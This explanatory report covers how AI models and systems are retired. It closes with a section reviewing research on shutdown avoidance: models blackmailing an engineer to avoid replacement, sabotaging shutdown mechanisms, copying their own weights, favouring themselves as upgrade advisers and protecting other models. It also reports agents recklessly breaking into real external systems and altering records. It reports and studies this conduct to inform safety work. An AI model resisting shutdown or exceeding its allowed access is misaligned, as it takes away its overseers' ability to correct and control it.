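The results on crises matter more for deciding whether to withdraw a model. People can become attached to a model that is worse at detecting when they are in danger, and they may object most strongly to losing it. Restoring GPT-4o in August 2025 let these users keep the model they preferred for six more months. If Keeman and Keeman's scores reflect real conversations, it also left some vulnerable people using a model that was more likely to miss a crisis.

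GPT-4o was easy to withdraw in most respects, because OpenAI had newer models ready on the same service, users kept their accounts, and rival companies also offered chatbots. The protests show that people can become strongly attached to a particular model in little more than a year, even when capable alternatives exist. We can't infer from them what would happen if a government withdrew every model of a certain kind and users had nowhere else to go.

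### What remains after an institution stops using AI

An institution can find a system harder to give up than an individual does, because its staff, records and procedures all adapt to the system. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title as a term for the effects that persist after an organisation withdraws an AI system. It distinguishes six kinds and gives a question an auditor could use to detect each.

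| Kind of debris | What remains | Question for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust of the institution | Do outsiders remain sceptical, even if the system never affected them? |
| Accountability | Problems that nobody is responsible for fixing | Can the institution name the person responsible for putting things right? |
| Capability | Lost skills and judgment | Could staff do the task competently today without the system? |
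| Data | Records that contain the system's errors | Do current records still include its classifications? |
| Procedural | Routines designed around the system | Do procedures still assume that its outputs exist? |
| Equity | Harm to particular people | Are people still suffering from its past decisions? |

The clearest example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to flag possibly fraudulent benefit claims, and the system treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some went bankrupt. In more than 1,600 cases, child protection services took children from their homes as an indirect result. The government resigned in January 2021, after the authority had stopped using the system.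 Later that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

This is good evidence of lasting harm, distrust and unresolved responsibility, but weaker evidence of dependence. The families suffered because officials had acted on false suspicions and pursued repayments harshly, not because the tax authority could no longer work without its software. If the government had withdrawn the system in 2014, it would have had fewer victims to compensate. With a system like this, every wrong decision adds to the cost of reversal, even if the institution never comes to rely on the system.

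There is less evidence for the other kinds of debris. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on a decade of the company's hiring records, in which most successful applicants were men, and the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project when it could not reliably correct this. Frimpong suggests that recruiters' habits might have continued to reflect the ratings, but says that this is an inference. No published investigation has examined how Amazon hired people afterwards.

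Ordinary business software provides a better example of lost skills. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, whose 2018 research Frimpong cites, studied a company that stopped using a program that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Its accountants had lost some of the knowledge they needed to do the work themselves and had to relearn it. A single case can't show how common this is, but it shows that an organisation may discover its dependence only after the software is gone.

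Frimpong proposes a decommissioning protocol of thirteen steps. The organisation first defines what would trigger a withdrawal. It then preserves the system's outputs and decision logs, and records the system's purpose and how people actually used it. Next it reviews failures and near misses, looks for errors in its data, checks whether procedures still rely on the system's outputs, and assesses what staff can still do and whom the system has harmed. Finally, it gives people a way to challenge past decisions, makes a named officer responsible, corrects the problems, informs the public and records the lessons. Each step requires evidence that an auditor could inspect, such as a comparison of written procedures before and after the withdrawal.

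Organisations have a reason not to do this work, because it produces evidence that others could use against them in court. A company that documents its failures candidly also bears costs that its competitors avoid. Frimpong therefore expects the protocol to spread only if regulators or large customers require it. He would also protect organisations that report failures in good faith, as aviation regulators protect people who report safety incidents. That protection would need limits, since victims of a system like the Dutch one need the same evidence to get compensation.

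Frimpong proposes the protocol but leaves testing its measures to later research. Some of these measures depend on early record-keeping. An organisation cannot preserve decision logs it never kept, or compare procedures before and after AI if nobody wrote down the earlier ones. Rules that require these records from the start would take little effort to follow and would make later withdrawal easier. They would be useful even if the system never had to be withdrawn, because investigators need the same records to trace a mistake.

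### Algorithms that public bodies cancelled

Joanna Redden and colleagues, in *Automating Public Services* (2022), identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. These included systems for assessing risks to children, predicting crime and detecting benefit fraud. Officials often cancelled a system because they doubted that it was effective. Court cases, protests by civil society groups and investigations by journalists also led to cancellations, and a cancellation often had several of these causes.

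In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Nari Johnson and colleagues analysed 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of harm it had caused or might cause. They describe a common process with six phases, some of which could repeat. Someone discovered a problem, worked out its cause and publicised it. Critics and the organisation then argued about what to do, the organisation decided, and it stopped using the algorithm. Features of the algorithm and of the organisation using it could make abandonment easier or harder.

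These studies show that organisations sometimes stop using algorithms they have already put into use. But both start from systems that were paused or given up, so they cannot show how many harmful systems remain in service. Most of the systems were also narrower than a general-purpose chatbot. A council that stops using one program to assess risks to children still has its social workers, but giving up an AI model that it uses for letters, records, translation and planning would mean replacing many things at once.

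An algorithm can have lasting effects even if it is withdrawn quickly. In 2020, when the pandemic prevented students from sitting their A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, examination authorities used algorithms to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. In England the adjustment lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades. Following protests, the government abandoned the algorithm four days after publishing the results. Students in more than 160 countries take these exams. For *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), Upol Ehsan and colleagues conducted 47 interviews over more than a year to study what happened in Bangladesh, and found that removing the algorithm had not undone its effects on students, teachers and parents.

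The government could act within four days because it could use teachers' grades instead. Schools had produced these grades as input for the algorithm, so they were an imperfect substitute, but they gave every student a result. The Dutch tax authority had no similar substitute for the families it had accused, and had to examine their cases and compensate them over several years.

An organisation can test whether it has a workable substitute for an AI system before it needs one. Managers could answer Frimpong's question about skills by asking staff to work for a day without the system, much as hospitals rehearse for failures of their electronic records. Repeating the exercise every year would show whether dependence was growing, which adoption figures cannot show.

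## How AI models and systems are retired today

AI companies usually retire a model within a few years, so an organisation that builds on one will eventually have to replace it. The companies publish the retirement dates, which makes routine retirement easy to study. Laws on withdrawing dangerous AI systems are newer, and some do not apply yet.

### From notice to the last request

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It emails customers who use the model through its own API and names a replacement. Customers can export a record showing which of their access keys still call the old model, and Anthropic advises them to test their software on the replacement well before the deadline. The old model works as usual until the last day, after which requests to it fail.

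OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months' notice for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. The promises apply to developers, and people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT had only 15 days' notice of its final retirement.

The table shows how much notice customers had of the retirement of ten models and how long each model was in service. The dates come from Anthropic's schedule, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its current schedule, and Google's *Gemini deprecations* and release notes. Where a company gives no release date, service is counted from the date in the model's name, so some service times are approximate. The retirement dates for GPT-5 and GPT-4o are still in the future.

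| Model | Notice | Last day | Days of notice | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 189 | 22 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | April 14, 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 62 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | June 5, 2026 | August 5, 2026 | 61 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 | 14 months |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 | 40 months |
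| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 | 29 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 18, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | 103 | 16 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | February 26, 2026 | March 9, 2026 | 11 | Under 4 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | October 8, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 0 | 56 days |

Anthropic's notice periods ranged from 63 to 189 days until late 2025, but all six since December 2025 have been between 60 and 62 days. OpenAI's are longer, though GPT-4o seems to be an exception to its policy. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in three months, half the notice it promises for generally available models, and it gave no safety or compliance reason in its schedule. Shorter notice may mean that customers now find it easier to switch models. It may also mean that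 providers feel little pressure to give customers more time, since those who left would face similar deadlines elsewhere.

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the shortest life of the ten. Google released it on August 13, 2026 at an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of the year. Eight weeks later, Google deprecated the model and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so customers' software kept working but with a different model.

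Amazon hosts other companies' models. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle* policy, requests to a retired model fail, and customers must move to a new one themselves. Microsoft upgrades most customers automatically, but those who pay for reserved capacity have to migrate on their own. On March 31, 2026, it moved standard customers from two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in eight regions where GPT-5.1 had not previously been available on that type of service.

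Automatic rerouting avoids an interruption, but a company that tested the old model may then rely on one it has never tested. An error is more disruptive but much easier to notice. For a system that sorts medical referrals, an error is probably safer, provided that staff can take over. Microsoft lets standard customers turn off automatic upgrades, in which case the service stops on the retirement date.

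Microsoft also gives customers the longest warning. When it launches a generally available model, it sets a retirement date, normally 18 months later, and it does not grant extensions. After 12 months it stops accepting new customers for the model. It chooses the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, since a better model may appear in the meantime.

Short service lives also make it harder to regulate individual models. A regulator that began investigating Gemini 3.7 Flash in its first week might still have been gathering evidence when Google replaced it. An order to withdraw that model would then have achieved little unless it also covered later models with the same fault.

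### Why providers retire models, and what they keep

Providers retire models mainly because running them is expensive. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Even when few people use a model, it occupies chips that a newer model could use for as long as it is kept available. OpenAI has also cited declining use, reliability and a wish to make it easier for developers to choose a model.

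Google's Gemini 2.5 models show how a shortage of capacity can lead to retirement. On September 18, 2026, Google limited the models to people who had used them before, to leave enough capacity for everyone. It said then that the models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. By mid-November, it planned to route requests for two of them to newer models from December 1, according to TecAdmin (2026), a website for system administrators.

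OpenAI offers some customers dedicated access to some retired models, so it must still have the weights of those models, but it does not commit in its schedule to keeping them.

Customers can lose more from a retirement if they use a fine-tuned version, which the provider has trained further on their own examples. They usually cannot move it to another company because it depends on weights that the provider keeps private. When OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would retire two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it let customers keep their fine-tuned versions. It now retires fine-tuned versions on the same day as the original model. From January 6, 2027, existing customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform, which is already closed to most others. Some customers will therefore have to replace a specialised model with a general one and better instructions.

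Microsoft will run fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 GPT-4o until October 1, 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI stops running them. Hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to a post on Microsoft's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). The different dates suggest that when a company retires a fine-tuned model depends more on commercial priorities than on technical limits.

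Customers can also lose access to a model before its official retirement date. Amazon gives either six months' or 45 days' notice for models it has launched since September 7, 2026. During the notice period, customers who don't use the model for 15 days may lose access to it. A company that makes software for yearly tax returns could lose its model well before the published date.

The retirement of OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, is unusual because OpenAI recommended no replacement. In March 2026 it gave developers six months' notice that it would remove both the model and the part of the API that produced videos. Of all these cases, this one most resembles a government withdrawing a whole class of models. But customers could still switch to rival products such as Google's Veo, which a government ban on all AI video generation would also have covered.

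### Anthropic's commitments and Claude Opus 3

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses extensively inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment does not settle who would hold the weights if Anthropic closed.

Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable. Researchers lose the chance to study older models and compare them with later ones. In tests, some Claude models acted against their developers' wishes when they faced replacement, and a less threatening retirement process might make this less likely. The most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Keeping a retired model's weights helps with all four concerns because the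 company can bring the model back.

Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use, and records any preferences it expresses about future models. The company keeps the transcripts with its own analysis, but does not promise to act on the preferences. Anthropic first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were generally neutral about its retirement, but it asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more help to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for those users.

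Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. Paying subscribers can still use the model in the Claude app, and developers can apply for API access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers liked its character and found it interesting to study. It has not committed to doing the same for other models.

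In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The company planned to publish weekly essays by Opus 3 for at least three months in a newsletter called Claude's Corner. Staff would review the essays but not edit them, and would block one only for a strong reason.

The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports the main criticism of this approach. Vulnerable people already tend to believe that chatbots are conscious. Critics argue that a company encourages this belief, and risks people's mental health for publicity, when it writes about a model's well-being or gives the model a newsletter. The article cites GPT-4o, which users described as a friend and doctors linked to psychotic episodes. More than 20,000 people had signed petitions against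 its retirement.

This criticism applies more strongly to the newsletter than to keeping the weights. Researchers have good reasons to preserve old models even if the models experience nothing. A newsletter in a model's name can lead readers to think of the model as a person, and Anthropic itself calls the project whimsical in some ways.

The interviews are weak evidence of what a model prefers, if it prefers anything. Anthropic acknowledges that the setting and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers. The interviewers suggested the idea of a blog to Opus 3, and a model trained to be helpful might have agreed to many other suggestions. Still, the interviews require few resources, and the transcripts could be useful to later researchers with better ways of interpreting them.

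### Guidance on closing a system down

Retiring a model is only part of closing down the system built around it. The main American guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Under its provision Govern 1.7, organisations should have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. Under Manage 2.4, they should decide in advance who can switch off a system that does not work as intended, and how.

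*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts this guidance for developers of advanced models. It quotes NIST's advice that development and deployment should stop "in a safe manner" where risks are unacceptable, such as when severe harm is already happening. The manner matters because a sudden shutdown can also hurt people who depend on the system. NIST's framework was still voluntary in August 2026, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

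ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is also voluntary, though auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. It covers how an organisation manages AI throughout a system's life, and one of its controls requires a record of the staff and skills used at each stage, including decommissioning. A customer can make certification a condition of a contract, which would make it binding on that supplier.

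Australia's technical standard for AI in government gives more detail. Under Statement 40, agencies "must" make a decommissioning plan that identifies which parts of the system they will shut down or reuse, and why. They must also study how closing the system would affect their work, what else depends on it, and how to keep services running. They have to tell staff, partners and users about the schedule and help them find alternatives. Statement 41 covers the shutdown itself, and Statement 42 the final records. The standard applies to government agencies, so it does not oblige private companies to plan for the end of products they sell to the public.

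The standard also distinguishes decommissioning a system from retiring one of its parts. According to *Decommission*, the overview of the three statements, decommissioning covers the whole working system, while an agency may retire a model or dataset at other times. An agency could therefore replace the model behind a benefits service several times without decommissioning the service.

Retiring an AI system often begins with a list of everything connected to it. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text from Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data on an EU website, recommends listing the sources that feed data into the system and the programs that use its results. Without this list, a bank might retire its fraud detector but leave one connection running, and customers would keep getting false alarms. For an important system, the text suggests briefly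 running the old and new versions side by side. If the system isn't being replaced, staff may need time to return to doing the work by hand.

The organisation must then find the personal data it holds, including training data, records of use and backup copies, and erase whatever the law does not require it to keep. One method is to encrypt the data and later destroy the key, which makes every copy unreadable. The weights are harder to deal with, because a model can memorise details about people in its training data, and these may remain after the original data is deleted. The training text advises organisations to treat an archived model as carefully as raw personal data unless they have checked that nobody can extract such details.

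### Laws that can force a withdrawal

The EU's AI Act goes further than this guidance because it can require companies to withdraw a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the businesses and public bodies using it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

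This duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules until December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duty begins on August 2, 2028, according to the *Article 20* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

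National authorities can already act under another part of the law, which came into force on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* page. If an authority investigates a risky system and finds that it breaks the Act, the authority must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The company has at most 15 working days to comply, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu, or about three weeks, compared with the 60 days that Anthropic gives its customers. However, many high-risk systems will have few requirements to meet until the postponed rules apply.

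The European Commission can request that a provider withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. Before it does, its AI Office can hold formal talks with the provider. If the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, and the provider offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

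California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill on frontier models, would have required developers to prepare for a shutdown. Before training one of the largest models, they would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. SB 53, which California passed later, contains no such duty.

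The EU can order a company to withdraw a model, but the order is of limited use if the company has never worked out how to stop every running copy quickly. SB 1047 would have required developers to prepare for such a shutdown, but it did not specify when they had to carry one out. A government that wanted to rely on withdrawal would need both the power to order it and a requirement that developers prepare for it.

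The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. In March 2026 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) began a two-year project on how to retire military AI systems. UNIDIR's *Decommissioning military AI systems* (2026) notes that software changes over time and doesn't wear out as a vehicle or a gun does, so it is hard to say when a system is no longer fit for use. The researchers will study how to recognise that point, what forms decommissioning can take, and whether repurposing a system should count as decommissioning. Armed forces and civilian companies also share technology and data, which complicates the decision to retire a system. The project is meant to contribute to international technical standards, but it creates no obligations for governments.

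### Why a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model

All these rules are much harder to apply to a model whose weights the developer has published. A provider can retire a hosted model because every request passes through its own computers or a partner's. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without the developer's permission or an internet connection. TecAdmin writes that a model on the reader's own server "never gets retired".

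Google was able to replace Gemini 3.7 Flash in a single day because customers could reach the model only through Google. In April 2026, it released Gemma 4 as an open-weight model. Google could stop offering Gemma 4 through its API, remove the files from its own sites and ask others to do the same, but it could not switch off copies on other people's machines. Users may also have fine-tuned, compressed or renamed their copies, making them harder to find.

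A government has more options than the developer for withdrawing a dangerous open-weight model. It can order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model. This would work best against very large models, because few people have the computers to run them at home. It would work much less well against small models, or against copies in countries that did not cooperate. A withdrawal could therefore reduce the model's use without ending it.

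The same property protects people who value a model. Some of GPT-4o's users asked OpenAI for a copy they could run independently, which they would already have had if the model were open-weight. Researchers can also return to exactly the same model years later to repeat an experiment. Publishing the weights is therefore an effective way to preserve a model, but it makes the model much harder for anyone to remove.

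### Three purposes that can conflict

A company may retire a model to end a product, to remove a danger, or to make room for newer models while preserving something of value. It should handle the model differently in each case.

| Purpose | Notice | Access afterwards | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a product | Long enough for customers to move | None needed once customers have moved | The company can keep or delete them |
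| Removing a danger | As short as safety requires | None, except perhaps for a few investigators | Deletion or very secure storage |
| Preserving something of value | Long enough to record how people used the model | For researchers, and perhaps for the public | Long-term storage |

Customers want long notice before a model is retired, but every extra day that a dangerous model stays in service can do harm. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore reserve the right to retire a model early for safety reasons. They would still have to weigh that harm against the effects of suddenly cutting off a hospital or a power company that relied on the model.

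Retiring an AI product can leave a danger in place. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but will let developers use two versions of it through the API until January 2027. If the main danger was that people became too attached to GPT-4o, removing it from the most popular chatbot probably helped a good deal, but developers could still use the API to build companion apps on the same model.

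Deleting a harmful model's weights prevents anyone from stealing them from the developer, but it also destroys evidence that investigators might need and makes a mistaken withdrawal permanent. When American export controls forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos models in 2026, the company kept the ability to restore them, and its schedule now lists both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as active.

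As a partial compromise, a company could store an encrypted copy of a dangerous model and give the key to a separate organisation, which could release the key to investigators or destroy it once they had finished. The company would still need to make sure that no unencrypted copies remained, which outsiders would have trouble checking.

A company can preserve a model at little cost by storing its weights, which Anthropic calls a small and low-cost step. But people can't talk to the model or study it while only its weights are stored. Keeping the model in service, as Anthropic has done with Opus 3, lets them do so but uses chips that could have gone to newer models.

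Providers could state in each notice why they are retiring the model. Customers who are losing an old but harmless model can reasonably ask for more time. If the provider is withdrawing a model because it is dangerous, customers need to know so that they can stop using it before the deadline.

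## Whether AI models act to avoid being shut down or replaced

Earlier machines stayed in service because people chose to keep them, but an AI agent that can send emails and run programs might act to prevent its own replacement. If agents often did this, the history of retiring older technologies would be a poor guide to retiring AI, because people withdrawing a system would also have to overcome its resistance.

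Some models have shown this behaviour, called shutdown avoidance, in most runs of certain tests. How often they show it depends heavily on their instructions and training, and there is little sign of it so far in real use.

### Why a system with a goal might resist

The main theoretical argument for expecting AI models to avoid shutdown is that a capable system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't pursue the goal once someone has stopped it. An agent that books flights and an agent that looks for cancer drugs would both do worse if someone switched them off, even if neither feared death. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals require some of the same intermediate steps. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) traces the argument to Stephen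 Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014).

A simple calculation shows when resistance would pay. Suppose p is the chance that the system achieves its goal if it keeps running, and s is the chance that somebody else achieves it after a shutdown. The cost of resisting, c, includes any importance the system attaches to obeying. A system that compared only these quantities would resist if:

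p − s > c

Suppose a system has a 0.9 chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running (p) and a 0.2 chance if it is shut down (s), and it gives the reasons against resisting a weight of 0.1 (c). Resisting makes sense for the system because p minus s is greater than c. That changes if an equally good successor takes over the goal, which raises s to 0.9, or if the system has already finished, which makes p and s both 1. It also changes if an order to stop outranks the task, which makes c very large. Researchers have tested all of these situations.

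In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved a related result, that the best strategies in mathematical models of decision-making tend to keep options open. Language models may not weigh outcomes as consistently as those mathematical models do. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines that fight to survive, so a model might imitate them and resist shutdown even when that would not help its goal.

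The earliest tests asked models what they preferred. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). Answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of what a model would do, so later researchers put models in situations where they could act.

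### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known experiment appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025), a report on the models' safety tests. Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Anthropic gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

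Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred to plead with decision-makers. In a few other tests it made unauthorised copies of its weights, but this was much rarer and happened only in extreme circumstances, such as when it was given planted evidence that its makers would train it to build weapons for a mercenary group.

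Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in a similar scenario. Researchers told each model to serve American interests, then showed it emails saying the company was adopting a global outlook and would replace the model that day. Across 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent, GPT-4o 15 per cent and Qwen3-235B 9 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never did with the standard instructions, but a small addition to them raised its rate to 12 per cent.

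The researchers also tested the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately. Either one alone could lead to harmful behaviour, while models that faced neither showed none. In one version, most models resorted to blackmail even though they had no assigned goal and the emails said that their successor had the same priorities.

That result does not fit the simple theory, because a model should have no reason to resist a successor that shares its priorities. In their written reasoning, some models questioned whether the successor really did share them, and if it did not, they would still have a reason to resist. Others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that the causes were a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

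### Contrived scenes and conflicting instructions

One objection is that the researchers had pushed the models towards blackmail. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* includes a test by Wyatt Walls, which suggested that the self-preservation depended on one line in the instructions about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Mowshowitz replied that people will routinely give AI systems instructions like this. The objection is a good reason not to treat 96 per cent as an estimate of how often models would blackmail anyone in practice, but a weaker reason to ignore the result, since companies also write careless instructions.

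The models might also have been role-playing a scenario they took to be fiction. When Anthropic told Claude to judge whether it was in a test before acting, Claude misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real. This counts against the role-play explanation, but a model's stated belief does not always reliably explain why it acts.

Conflicting instructions were the main problem in another well-known experiment. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, gave models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

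*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to save finished work.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
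| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, plus news that a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it often took the shutdown message for a puzzle. In the version with a warning, 89 per cent of its failures included some speculation that the message was part of the real challenge.

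Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance to shutdown better than a survival drive does, though a mild preference for staying on could still exist. They do not claim their wording of the instructions would work everywhere. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and they were less effective than DeepMind's when the DeepMind team tried them.

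These results fit the calculation well. The models stopped resisting when the order to stop outranked the task, and when there was no task left to finish. In the comments on the article, one reader argued that a model that resists to finish its maths is already reasoning in the way the theory warns about, and that nobody can write an exception for every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers answered that a goal from the instructions is much less dangerous than one a model carries from task to task, because further instructions can override it. They disagree mostly about whether long training on difficult tasks will make future models put finishing them above obeying.

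### Tests and training in 2026

Models that have learned to deny any wish to survive may still favour themselves when they make decisions. To test this, Migliarini and colleagues gave 23 models 1,000 comparisons between an AI system already in use and a proposed replacement that scored up to 5 percentage points better on average. Each model judged every comparison twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of comparisons in which a model advised keeping the current system when it played that system, but switching when it played the replacement.

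Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast, without extended reasoning, reached 78 per cent and GPT-5.2 reached 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for GPT-5.1 and under 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models favoured themselves most when the replacement was only slightly better, and often cited switching costs that they dismissed when cast as the replacement. In another version, run on six models, the current system was known to be more likely to produce malicious code, yet rates still ranged from 31 to 78 per cent.

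A model told to speak as one of the two systems might argue for that system just because it was given the role, so Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to compare the two as outsiders. The advice models gave as the replacement mostly matched this neutral advice, but the advice the most biased models gave as the current system often didn't. The role clearly distorted their judgement, although this doesn't establish a motive, and the models could only advise on the upgrade, not block it. A company would still be wise not to ask a model whether to replace it. In a further test, Sonnet 4.5 erred the other way and often accepted replacement by models with worse scores, which also makes it a poor adviser on upgrades.

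Training has changed the results of the blackmail test. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. This shows a developer can remove a known form of shutdown avoidance, but it is weaker evidence of how models will behave in unfamiliar situations. When Anthropic simulated a wider range of workplaces in 2026, it found agents altering records and hiding a code change.

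Models may also protect one another. A University of California study found that some models acted to preserve others, and did so more often when they had information that other models were present, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human concern for others or avoiding what they treated as harm to another agent. Protecting another model usually doesn't help a model complete its own task, so the simple theory does not explain this behavior well. The finding is a reason for caution about giving one AI system sole responsibility for shutting down another.

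*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence exists but has serious limitations. The rating is not a probability. No study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

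*得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a milder case that arose in ordinary work at OpenAI. An internal model working as a research assistant read in a staff conversation that a system update would shut down the copy doing that work. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. Instead it saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new set-up. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider this misaligned, but said a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. A conscientious employee might have done much the same, so it is hard to write a rule that forbids dangerous preparations for shutdown but allows helpful ones.

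### Finishing a task recklessly

The most serious incidents of 2026 had a different cause. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and then entered a security company's database.

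Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning, and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, which it calls recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. In July it had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models said they believed.

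Some details suggest that the models were not trying to avoid shutdown. An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, though it usually continued when researchers reran parts of the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. A working way to stop might have prevented the harm.

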